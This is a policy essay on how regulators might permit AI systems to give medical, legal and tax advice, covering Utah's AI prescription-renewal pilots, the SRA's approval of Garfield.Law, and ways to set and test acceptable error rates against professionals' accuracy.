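In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products and on decision support. At the end of the month, it replaced the decision support guidance again with the current version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Both revised documents let more products reach the market without prior review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), though the FDA's separate policies on software for patients and caregivers remain in place. Boubker, of the law firm Foley & Lardner, reads the two documents as applying to AI chatbots. They mainly help companies work out whether a product needs review, not how accurate it must be.

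The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports. The guidance covered whether the software's output has a valid medical connection to the patient's condition, whether the software calculates that output correctly, and whether it produces meaningful results in its intended patients. The Oxford trial tested chatbots on something close to the last of these. Makers of devices that need review must still provide evidence, but they no longer have that general description of what it should include.

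In July, an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Device law could in principle allow regulators to authorise a chatbot based on test results, but this has not yet happened. As in the US, whether EU and UK device rules apply depends on the purpose the manufacturer states for the product, so a general-purpose assistant can fall outside them.

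### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 with the power to temporarily suspend some rules for companies that want to try out AI. In January 2026, a system made by Doctronic began handling prescription renewals there. The system is much narrower than ChatGPT, so it is a useful test of how permission might work for a well-defined task.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For 12 months, the state's licensing division won't enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against renewals that follow the agreed procedure. The agreement waives no federal law, and patients who are harmed can still sue.

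A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database. She then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

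The agreement covers 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs. The list still ranges from vitamin E to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which could do far more damage than the vitamin if wrongly renewed.

Utah later approved a second renewal system, made by Legion, for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion's terms in a comparison of the two programmes.

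| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs covered | 192 common drugs | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs for depression |
| A doctor checks before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Agreement with doctors needed at that stage | No figure given | More than 98% |
| A doctor checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement with doctors needed at that stage | No figure given | More than 99% |
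| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Legion's system also can't renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. Legion's agreement comes closest to a rule in which a measured error rate determines what an AI system may do. It allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and at most nine in the next 1,000.

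Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't set a pass mark. In an April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, Utah Department of Commerce officials wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" before doctors stop checking each renewal in advance, and in practice the officials decide what counts as consistent.

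### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Where they didn't, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

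Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72, and in about two of those neither doctor was satisfied with the information it had gathered. Of the 28 requests it passed on, doctors thought about 19 needed a doctor and nine didn't. A doctor who wants more information hasn't necessarily found a dangerous error, and the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written after about three months, reports no serious safety incidents. No disagreement reported by then was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

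The 97% figure is generous, though, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, but the state has since started an independent review.

Neither the 91% nor the 97% would meet Legion's 98% requirement, but Doctronic might still be as good as a doctor. According to the slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree on only 91% of renewals, an ordinary doctor would probably fail Legion's test too. The two companies may also count disagreements differently, in which case the percentages aren't comparable.

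A more basic problem is that an overall agreement rate hides differences between drugs. If each patient renews one drug, the first 250 patients will provide an average of 1.3 cases for each of the 192 drugs, and all 1,250 will provide between six and seven. Since common drugs will account for most of the cases, the state could easily finish both stages knowing almost nothing about how the system handles some of the riskier drugs.

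It is also unclear how many renewals doctors will review in the second stage. The agreement requires them to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

### The dispute with the medical board

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of a patient on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer, which can make the drug dangerous.

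The state refused, mainly because doctors were still approving every renewal. Their oversight is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it doesn't show that the later stages will be safe.

The two sides also disagree about what to compare the system with. The board describes a doctor who reassesses the patient each time, while Doctronic's proposal describes clinicians who often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. In May, the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to patients' health records, and compared the information the system uses with what renewal decisions are usually based on. If many doctors renew with little information, Doctronic's questions could be an improvement even if they fall short of a proper appointment. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure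 most of them later.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have asked for evidence on refills before the launch. In the main study in Doctronic's proposal, the company's own staff compared the system with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of them. That result is relevant to the system's medical knowledge, but a patient renewing a blood pressure drug already has a diagnosis. For renewals, the system's ability to detect changes in the patient's circumstances is more important.

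Other critics question whether a state can give this permission. Doctronic's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts think it is a device that the FDA should regulate. The company wouldn't tell reporters whether it had sought the FDA's permission. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) also examines the agency's role. Utah's agreement doesn't settle the question, since it leaves Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits.

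Despite the dispute, the state has expanded the experiment. Bruce (2026) lists pilots by Nolla and August AI alongside the first two in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, with two large health systems taking part. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. The state has also set up a working group with the medical board. A separate *Clinical AI Advisory Network* of physicians, researchers and lawyers now reviews proposals and helps set standards of evidence, though the office still makes every decision.

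### Garfield and the ban on case law

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims courts. The AI drafts letters and court documents from facts the client supplies.

Garfield may not propose case law. The SRA called this "a high-risk area" for language models and used the restriction as one way to manage the risk of hallucinations. In the Japanese bar exam study, models were far less reliable at citing court decisions than statutes, which supports the restriction. The restriction also limits Garfield relatively little, because a claim for an unpaid invoice usually depends on whether the customer ordered the work and paid for it.

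The SRA also requires the client to approve each step, the firm to supervise claims more closely during the launch phase, and named solicitors to be responsible for everything the system produces. Like any regulated law firm, Garfield must carry insurance. It says it won't advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*.

Clients who approve letters are good at catching factual errors but poor at catching legal ones. A plumber will notice if a letter gives the wrong amount or customer name, but he probably won't notice if it claims the wrong rate of interest. The solicitors' supervision therefore matters more, and they will also have to catch errors that don't involve precedents, such as a missed deadline.

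Authorisation took eight months. The SRA examined "the product, the people involved and the risks", according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, and sought reassurance about checks on the quality of work, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It announced no maximum error rate. It authorised a law firm with a particular way of working, and the permission depends at least as much on the solicitors as on the software. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* reports that a second AI-based firm, LawFairy, has followed.

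General-purpose assistants face none of these conditions when they give legal advice in England. English law reserves certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, but giving legal advice isn't one of them. ChatGPT may therefore tell the plumber which precedents support his claim, but Garfield may not, even though it is backed by solicitors and insurance.

### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

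Utah has also discussed a more permanent arrangement. Its slides for the medical board describe a model based on how doctors qualify:

- The FDA would evaluate the system's training, much as medical schools and exams do for a student.
- The system would go through a "digital residency" that the state monitors, like a junior doctor working under supervision.
- The licensing division would continue to enforce professional rules afterwards.

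The slides present this as one of four possibilities. The others are to keep AI under a physician's oversight, to require evidence from structured trials, and to monitor a system throughout its life for bias, adverse outcomes and changes in the model's behaviour. These could easily be combined. Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have gone further and introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

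Doctronic's pilot already resembles the residency stage of the model. A state that adopted the model now would lack the medical school stage that comes before it, because the FDA has authorised no chatbot and has signalled that it will mostly not intervene.

Bressman is open to AI prescribing but wants systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He compares the present with American medicine in the early 20th century, before the profession agreed on national standards for training and licensing. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejects the comparison between software and doctors. It argues that software shouldn't renew prescriptions on its own and that calling it an "AI doctor" misleads patients. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes most of the opposition to health workers' economic fears. He may be partly right, but his explanation doesn't address Smith's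 point about the patient with an ulcer.

A better reason to doubt the analogy is that a chatbot that can answer hard questions may still fail easier ones. Doctors usually don't, so an exam works for them even though it can cover only a small part of medicine. ChatGPT Health recognised a raised carbon dioxide level as a warning sign in an asthma patient but still recommended waiting. A licensing exam for AI would have to test many more situations directly, including simple ones.

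Discipline would also work differently. A suspended doctor's patients can go to another doctor, but suspending a model that millions of people use would cut them all off on the same day, so regulators might hesitate to do it. However, a developer can correct a mistake for every user at once, which no medical board can do with its doctors.

### Licensing the engineers

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes licensing the people who build AI systems. Engineers would need training and proof of competence before working on commercial AI products. They would also have to follow technical and ethical standards that the profession develops for each field, and those who fell below the standard could lose their livelihood. Sharma wants to give engineers the independence to refuse when a company asks them to release something unsafe.

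Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some of them within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients. Licensed engineers might well have prevented these errors, because a competent professional should recognise them.

Wrong answers from general-purpose assistants are often of another kind. A model can give an outdated tax rate even when every engineer worked carefully, because nobody checked that particular fact. Licensing an engineer also doesn't show whether the finished product answers questions about tenancy law correctly. Sharma's proposal could make developers more careful about testing, but it couldn't replace the tests. Licensing the system would have the opposite weakness, because the system might pass while its developers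 remained under pressure to rush out the next version.

### A general-purpose assistant under these schemes

Each permission granted so far covers a narrow task. To get permission for everything ChatGPT does, OpenAI would first have to list the tasks. Device law would require evidence for each medical use, and Utah's method would require doctors to check cases of each use.

Suppose a developer lists 80 tasks, 20 each in law, medicine, tax and finance, and has experts check 1,250 cases of each task, as in Utah. At ten minutes per case, checking all 100,000 cases would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten people working full time for a year. A large AI company could easily afford this, even several times a year.

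These rules are difficult to apply to chatbots because users don't stick to a list of permitted tasks. A tenant may begin with a question about notice periods, mention that she has stopped taking her antidepressants, and then ask whether she can withdraw money from her pension to pay the rent. Each part might be on the list, but testers may never have seen the combination. Users would also have to wait for an expert to approve the answer in the first 250 cases of each task, which removes much of the reason to use a chatbot.

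Updates are a problem even for narrow systems. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it too cautious. Such a change may be sensible, but the agreement doesn't require the count of 250 patients to restart afterward. The version that renews prescriptions on its own could therefore differ from the one doctors checked.

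General-purpose assistants change much more. Artificial Analysis scored three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, while Garfield's authorisation took eight months. A regulator working at that speed would approve a model that its developer had already replaced. American medical device law partly solves this by letting a manufacturer get planned changes approved in advance if it specifies how it will test them. This works better for adjusting a warning threshold than for releasing a newly trained model, because nobody can describe the new model's new mistakes beforehand.

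Garfield's conditions would be easier to adapt in one respect, because a developer could block a type of answer that tests have shown to be unreliable, such as case citations the assistant hasn't looked up, until a new version does better. But the SRA also required named solicitors to be accountable for the system's work, and no group of professionals could supervise hundreds of millions of users' conversations in the same way.

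A developer could instead seek permission for a single function, such as renewing prescriptions inside ChatGPT, and leave the rest of the assistant unlicensed. The renewal function would follow a tested procedure with support from doctors. But if it refused a renewal, the patient could still ask the unlicensed part of the assistant whether it is safe to keep taking her old pills.

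## Choosing an acceptable error rate

Utah requires Legion's system to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 prescription renewals it handles. Whether 98% is strict enough depends on what a wrong renewal does to a patient and on what happens to the patients the system turns away, since it could reach 98% by renewing only the easiest prescriptions. An error limit for a general-purpose assistant also has to weigh the harm from wrong answers against the harm from unanswered questions.

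One way to weigh them is to calculate the expected loss, which is the average harm per question. If a correct answer causes no loss, then:

expected loss = w·H + a·h

Here w is the share of answers that are wrong and a is the share of questions the assistant doesn't answer. H is the harm from a wrong answer and h is the harm from no answer. Both harms must be in the same unit, such as pounds or days in hospital. The calculations below count partially correct answers as abstentions, which is slightly harsh, because an answer that is nearly precise enough is usually better than none.

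### How much worse is a wrong answer than no answer?

On the revised AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and leaves 9.5 without a full answer. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures are about 2 and 49.5. Switching from Argon to Fable 5.1 therefore means about 20 more wrong answers and 40 fewer questions without a full answer. The switch reduces expected harm only if a wrong answer is less than about twice as harmful as not getting a full answer.

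The Omniscience Index assumes that same ratio of 2, because an abstention scores one point below a correct answer and a wrong answer scores two points below. If wrong answers instead carried the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, the ratio would be 1.5 and Fable 5.1 would be clearly ahead.

The table shows the expected loss per 100 questions at four ratios, counting the harm from one missing answer as 1. For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis scores imply about 12 wrong answers and 9 missing or partial ones.

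| Harm of a wrong answer (no answer = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 | 54 | 98 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 21 | 33 | 57 | 129 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52 | 54 | 58 | 72 |
| A chatbot that never answers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a ratio of ten, Argon comes first and both Claude models do worse than a chatbot that refuses every question. Fable 5.2, which leads the index, beats Argon only up to a ratio of about four.

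The ratio at which a model stops being better than giving no answer is 1 + (correct answers ÷ wrong answers). It is about 4 for Fable 5.1, nearly 8 for Fable 5.2 and 23 for Argon. A regulator could estimate how harmful a wrong answer is in some area and admit only models whose ratio is higher. These models would do much better on ordinary questions, because the AA-Omniscience questions are so hard. A chatbot that answers 95 ordinary questions correctly and five wrongly has a ratio of 20.

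The choice of questions can still decide whether a model passes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for the model on the original question set, or 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. At a ratio of ten, its expected loss was worse than that of answering nothing on the original set (about 118) but much better on the revised set (72). The comparison with Fable 5.1 hardly changed, since the two models have the same expected loss at a ratio of about two on both sets. The revision would therefore have affected a rule based on rankings less than one with a fixed pass mark.

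### What the person would do without the assistant

The harm from getting no answer depends on what the person does next. Suppose the tenant with the eviction notice would lose £4,000 if she acted on a wrong answer about whether it is valid. A solicitor charges £300 and is wrong 5% of the time, so using one costs her £500 on average (£300 plus 5% of £4,000). If she can't afford a solicitor and guesses, she is wrong half the time and loses £2,000 on average.

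A free chatbot that always answers and is wrong 15% of the time would cost her £600 on average, which is worse than the solicitor but much better than a guess. The highest acceptable error rate is 12.5% if the alternative is the solicitor and 50% if it is a guess.

A rule has to cover both kinds of tenant. Suppose 32% would otherwise guess, which is the Legal Services Board's figure for the share of adults with a legal problem who get no professional support, and the other 68% would see a solicitor. The average loss without the chatbot is then £980, and the limit becomes 24.5%. Only the 32% comes from data, and some of the people it covers may have managed well alone. The calculation also assumes that tenants use the chatbot instead of a solicitor. In the JUSTICE survey, nearly all chatbot users also turned to other sources, which probably limits the damage from a wrong answer.

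It is harder to use people's need for medical help to set a limit on the error rate. Many symptoms clear up without a doctor, so not all of the people in the KFF poll who asked AI about their physical health and never followed up with a professional missed care they needed.

A web search is free too, and far more people use one for health questions than use AI. The control group in the Oxford trial did better than the chatbot users at naming the condition, so those chatbots might have been the wrong choice for anyone able to search, even if they were better than guessing. The models are now old, however, and a search is no longer clearly separate from a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers shown with some search results, had passed two billion monthly users by July 2025, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Researchers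 who compare chatbots with search now have to decide whether to include those answers in the search results.

### How often professionals are wrong

Many people would probably accept a chatbot that was as accurate as a doctor. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland et al., 2021) gives one measure of doctors' accuracy. GPs reviewed the notes of 2,057 adult consultations at 21 English practices, looking for cases in which the doctor could have made the right diagnosis, or made it sooner, from the evidence available. They found such a missed opportunity in 4.3% of consultations and judged that 37% of these led to moderate or severe harm, which is about 1.6% of all consultations.

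The 4.3% depends on how the reviewers settled their disagreements. Two of them first read each set of notes separately. Both saw a missed opportunity in 35 consultations (1.7%), and at least one of them saw it in 207 (10%). The reviewers arrived at 4.3% by discussing the disputed cases. Nearly half of the consultations involved no new diagnosis, and leaving these out would roughly double the rate.

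A missed opportunity is also a narrower category than a wrong answer. The reviewers would not have counted a misdiagnosis against the doctor if the illness had looked exactly like something else, whereas a chatbot would normally be marked wrong for the same mistake on a question set.

Error rates also differ widely within medicine, so "as good as a doctor" could mean almost any error rate from 2% to 15%. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* cites rates of 2% to 5% in radiology and pathology, and up to 15% in other clinical fields. An official review cited in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* estimated that American emergency departments make more than 7 million diagnostic errors in 130 million visits a year, or roughly one in every 20 visits. About 350,000 of these errors, or one in every 370 visits, involve serious harm. *Incidence,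 contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 hospital inpatients (15%), and 43 of those 52 came to some harm.

Tax preparers do much worse in the tests that exist. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent undercover staff to 19 randomly chosen paid preparers. Only two calculated the right refund, according to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, and 12 left out cash income. The errors ranged from refunds that were $52 too small to refunds that were more than $3,700 too large. GAO warns that the sample is too small to support reliable conclusions about preparers in general.

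Official audit data cover many more returns and support the same conclusion. Pew Charitable Trusts' *GAO Paid Tax Preparers More Likely to Err Than You* (2014) reports GAO's estimate that 60% of returns done by paid preparers from 2006 to 2009 contained errors, compared with 50% of returns that taxpayers did themselves. People with complicated finances are more likely to pay for help, which may explain some of the gap.

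Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* reports that about 56% of the more than 684,000 registered preparers have no professional credential. The US tax authority began to introduce tests and training requirements for preparers in 2010, but the courts ruled that it lacked the power. More than 85 million American taxpayers, or 57%, used a paid preparer in the 2024 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026).

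During the 2025 filing season, the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a non-profit, sent mystery shoppers to 53 tax preparers. Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* reports that uncredentialed preparers often made basic errors and inflated deductions. MY-CPE's *Mystery shoppers expose a bigger problem in tax preparation* reports that every return was wrong in one scenario with a simple household.

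Claude Opus 5.5's 64% on TaxLab looks excellent beside tax preparers' two correct refunds out of 19, though the cases were different and the models had official guidance. A certified accountant might well do better, but nobody has published results for accountants on TaxLab. If regulators ban tax chatbots on the assumption that people will use an accountant instead, some people could end up with a preparer who has never passed an exam.

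In law, what a chatbot is compared with matters less than how many times worse a seriously wrong answer is than an incomplete one. That ratio determines whether ChatGPT or the lawyers did better in the Vals AI test.

### From an error rate to a permission

A single error limit for a whole field is the easiest rule to write, but an assistant can meet it while getting every question on one topic wrong. Suppose an assistant may answer medical questions if at most 3% of its test answers are wrong, and 2% of the test questions are about drug doses. An assistant that got every dose wrong would still pass if it made mistakes on only 1% of the other questions.

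One of those doses might be for methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients normally take once a week. Taking it every day can be fatal. A single error limit for all of medicine would let the assistant advise on methotrexate doses as long as it answered questions about colds and sprained ankles well enough.

Separate error limits for each type of question would catch the problem with doses. They would also fit the evidence better, because error rates differ so much within a single field. Garfield's authorisation already includes a rule of this kind, the ban on case law.

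Filing deadlines are harder to treat as a single type of question. The due date for a tax return is the same for most people, and a chatbot can look it up. The deadline for an appeal may depend on which court is involved, when the decision arrived and whether the person has already asked for a review. A chatbot could be nearly perfect on tax deadlines and poor on appeal deadlines. Regulators could define narrower types, but each would need its own test, and the software would have to recognise the type from the user's question. A filter that recognises 95% of the questions it should block still lets one in 20 through.

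A rule could instead set the limit according to severity. If a regulator accepts an average harm of £2 per answer, an error that costs £100 may occur in 2% of answers, but one that costs £10,000 may occur in only 0.02%, or one answer in 5,000. The limit would rightly be much lower for answers about methotrexate than for answers about vitamin C. But verifying such low limits would take an enormous test, and the assistant often can't determine how severe an error would be. Filing a day late might mean a small penalty for one person and the loss of a right to appeal for another, and the user's first message may not include enough detail to distinguish the two cases.

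An assistant could also get permission on condition that it refers some users to a professional. The share of users who end up acting on a wrong answer would then be roughly:

w × (1 − share who follow the referral × share of errors the professional catches)

In the KFF poll, 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health then saw a professional. If the same share of users followed a chatbot's referral and the professional caught 90% of the errors, an error rate of 4% would fall to about 1.9%. The people in the poll had their own reasons for going, so a chatbot's referral might persuade fewer people or more.

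Referring users to a professional works well for drug doses, because a pharmacist can check a dose in a few minutes. It works less well for deadlines, since an appointment with a solicitor next week is useless if the appeal is due tomorrow. For deadlines, the assistant could give the earliest date that might apply and tell the user to confirm it with the court. Filing too early usually does little harm, so this makes a mistake less serious without making the model more accurate.

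The most workable rule would probably combine these designs by defining types of question narrowly, setting the strictest limits where errors do the most harm, and requiring a referral wherever the assistant can't meet the limit. A single percentage would be simpler, but it would permit the methotrexate mistake.

### Rare disasters

An average error rate can hide rare disasters, for doctors as well as chatbots. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites estimates that doctors miss 2.2% of heart attacks but 62.1% of spinal abscesses, so an overall rate would understate the risk to a patient with an abscess.

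The expected-loss formula can understate the loss if a regulator uses one average error rate and one average harm. Suppose that for 990 of 1,000 questions, a wrong answer causes £10 of harm and the assistant is wrong 2% of the time. For the other ten, a wrong answer causes £100,000 of harm and the assistant is wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is 2.2%, and multiplying it by the average harm gives an expected loss of about £22,000 for the 1,000 questions. Calculating the loss for each group separately gives a total of about £200,000, nearly all of it from the ten high-harm questions.

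A regulator has to calculate the loss for each group before adding the groups together. Even then, a company can offset one death against many small conveniences. A regulator that finds this unacceptable can add a separate cap on severe errors that applies however well the chatbot performs elsewhere.

### One mistake, many users

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that the scale of AI Overviews should worry people more than their accuracy rate. He called the result "misinformation operating at industrial scale". Each week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions. If one in 1,000 of them came to harm by following its answer, 300,000 people would be harmed each week.

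A large number of errors doesn't by itself make a chatbot worse than the people it might replace. English general practice handles an estimated 340 million consultations a year, and Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues conclude that missed diagnoses put several million patients a year at risk of avoidable harm. If a chatbot answers as many questions as a thousand doctors together, and its errors are as frequent and as severe as theirs, it does the same amount of harm.

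The main difference between chatbots and human advisers is that a chatbot's errors are less independent. Suppose a million people ask about the same deadline. If they are split equally among a thousand advisers, each with an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about 10,000 people will get the wrong date. If one model gives everyone the same answer and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number is also 10,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million. Asking the same chatbot again won't help much, whereas a second adviser would probably notice the mistake.

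A repeated mistake is also easier to find and correct. If 10,000 people a day ask the question, 600,000 will see the wrong date if the developer takes 60 days to fix the answer, compared with 20,000 if it takes two days. A rule could therefore limit both how often errors occur and how long a known error may remain, and require the developer to warn affected users it can identify from its records.

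### People who cannot pay

Oliver Roberts, who criticised New York's original bill, argued that restricting chatbots hurts people who can't afford a lawyer. The comparison of tenants supports him. A tenant who would otherwise guess is better off with any chatbot that is wrong less than 50% of the time, but a limit designed for people with solicitors would deny her any chatbot that is wrong more than 12.5% of the time.

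But she may also lose more from a wrong answer. A homeowner with savings can absorb an unexpected tax bill of £2,000, while someone without savings might miss the rent because of it. She also has no solicitor who might catch the mistake in time. Being poor can therefore increase both H and h, so it doesn't automatically justify a looser limit.

It seems better for a regulator to set the error limit for each type of question, based on what other help is realistically available, than to set a looser limit for people with no other source of help. A looser limit for those people would require the assistant to find out who they were, and the law would openly accept worse advice for poorer people. A pharmacist will usually check a methotrexate dose for free, so a strict limit for dosing questions would deprive few people of an answer. A strict limit for questions about eviction appeals could leave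 many tenants without help before the deadline passes.

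## What evaluation the rules would need

A strict error limit for drug doses and a looser one for eviction appeals are useful only if someone can check whether an assistant meets them. Existing tests can't show this, because most use questions chosen to compare models. No official programme appears to test general-purpose assistants on legal, tax or financial advice. The closest is Utah's review of prescription renewals, which covers a single task.

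Tests of voting questions offer some useful lessons. Nobody needs a licence to explain how to vote, but a voter's question resembles the tenant's because the answer depends on local rules that keep changing, and a wrong date can make her lose a right. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research non-profit, tested six assistants (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They asked each assistant 20 questions about each of ten American states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 400 answers per assistant.

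### Questions people really ask

A regulator can apply an error rate to real users only if the test questions resemble theirs. The obvious source is the developer's conversation records. The regulator should draw the random sample itself, since a developer could leave out awkward topics. Testers should keep the original wording. If a tenant didn't mention when her landlord delivered a notice, the test question shouldn't either, and an assistant that asks for the date should get full marks.

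De la Fuente and colleagues had no such records, so they asked current and former election officials what voters want to know. Of the 20 questions for each state, 15 were ordinary voter questions. The other five contained false or misleading claims, and the researchers rightly scored them separately. Testers of legal or medical advice could likewise consult court clerks and pharmacists, though people who contact a court may ask better questions than people who only ask a chatbot.

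Developers sometimes test models on conversations in which a user complained. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a single test, on "cases flagged by users". Such cases are good for checking whether a new model still makes known mistakes, but they are a poor basis for an error rate because they leave out mistakes that users didn't notice, such as a wrong date that a tenant believed.

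Random samples miss rare questions. If one health question in 2,000 is about methotrexate, a sample of 10,000 will contain about five of them. Testers would have to add more and then weight each group by how often people ask about it:

overall error rate = sum over all groups of (share of real questions × error rate in that group)

The regulator needs the separate rates as well as the total. In the voting test, 71% of English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. If one voter in ten asked in Spanish, the combined figure would be 69%, which would almost completely hide the problem. The gap also varied between assistants. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 7 points lower in Spanish, while the rate for Meta's Muse Spark was 23 points lower, at 38% compared with 61%. A permission based on English questions shouldn't extend to Spanish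 ones.

Testers cannot cover every place. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that American election rules vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions. Testers could draw places at random, in proportion to population, and add some where the law has just changed. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because of recent legal changes and lawsuits, so they warn that their results reflect higher-risk places rather than the whole country. For a permission, it would be worth reporting results for the random and added places separately.

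### Keeping the questions secret

A regulator would have to keep most of its test questions private, as Artificial Analysis does, because developers seeking legal permission would have a strong motive to train their models on the questions.

Testing can leak the questions, because each one goes to the developer's computers. The regulator could forbid the developer to keep them, but it would have trouble checking whether the developer had complied. It would be more practical to replace perhaps a third of the questions each time and keep the rest, so that testers can compare old and new results. If an assistant does much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

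Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to challenge a bad result. After Forum AI studied chatbots' accuracy on news, an Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A developer that had lost a permission would have a stronger case for seeing the questions it failed. The regulator could show it those questions and then stop using them.

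### Grading the answers

Before grading, de la Fuente and colleagues used official sources to write a reference answer to each ordinary question, including the deadlines, exceptions and any expected changes in the law. A language model compared each chatbot's answer with the reference and listed possible problems, then a team of seven analysts decided the grade. Analysts independently graded 300 answers again to check that their grading was consistent.

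Before a regulator permits chatbots to give regulated advice, two qualified people should mark each test answer without knowing its source, and a third should settle disagreements. Professionals should write some of the answers, so that the regulator can compare the chatbots' scores with those the same graders give a lawyer or pharmacist. Testers would have to put all the answers in the same plain format, since headings and bullet points make a chatbot's answers easy to recognize.

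When errors are rare, graders can have high overall agreement even if they seldom agree on which cases contain errors. In the study of English GPs by Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, the two reviewers agreed on about 92% of consultations, mostly because both saw nothing wrong. When at least one reviewer saw a missed diagnosis, both saw it only 17% of the time. A regulator that wants to limit serious errors should ask for this second measure of agreement.

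Expert checking is also slow. In *HALLUHARD* (2026), by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, two postgraduates took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The automated judge matched their agreed verdict 87.9% of the time, more often than the two other automated judges tested.

That is good enough to rank models on a test where even the best setup has a hallucination rate of about 30%, but not to enforce a limit of 1%. Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 1% of its answers. An automated judge catches 90% of these errors and wrongly fails 2% of the good answers. The measured error rate is then:

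(1% × 90%) + (99% × 2%) = 2.9%

The assistant appears to make nearly three times as many serious errors as it does, and about two thirds of its recorded errors are false alarms. In a test of 10,000 answers, experts can remove the false alarms by reading all 288 answers that the judge fails. They also need to read a random sample of the answers that the judge passes, because it has missed ten of the 100 serious errors.

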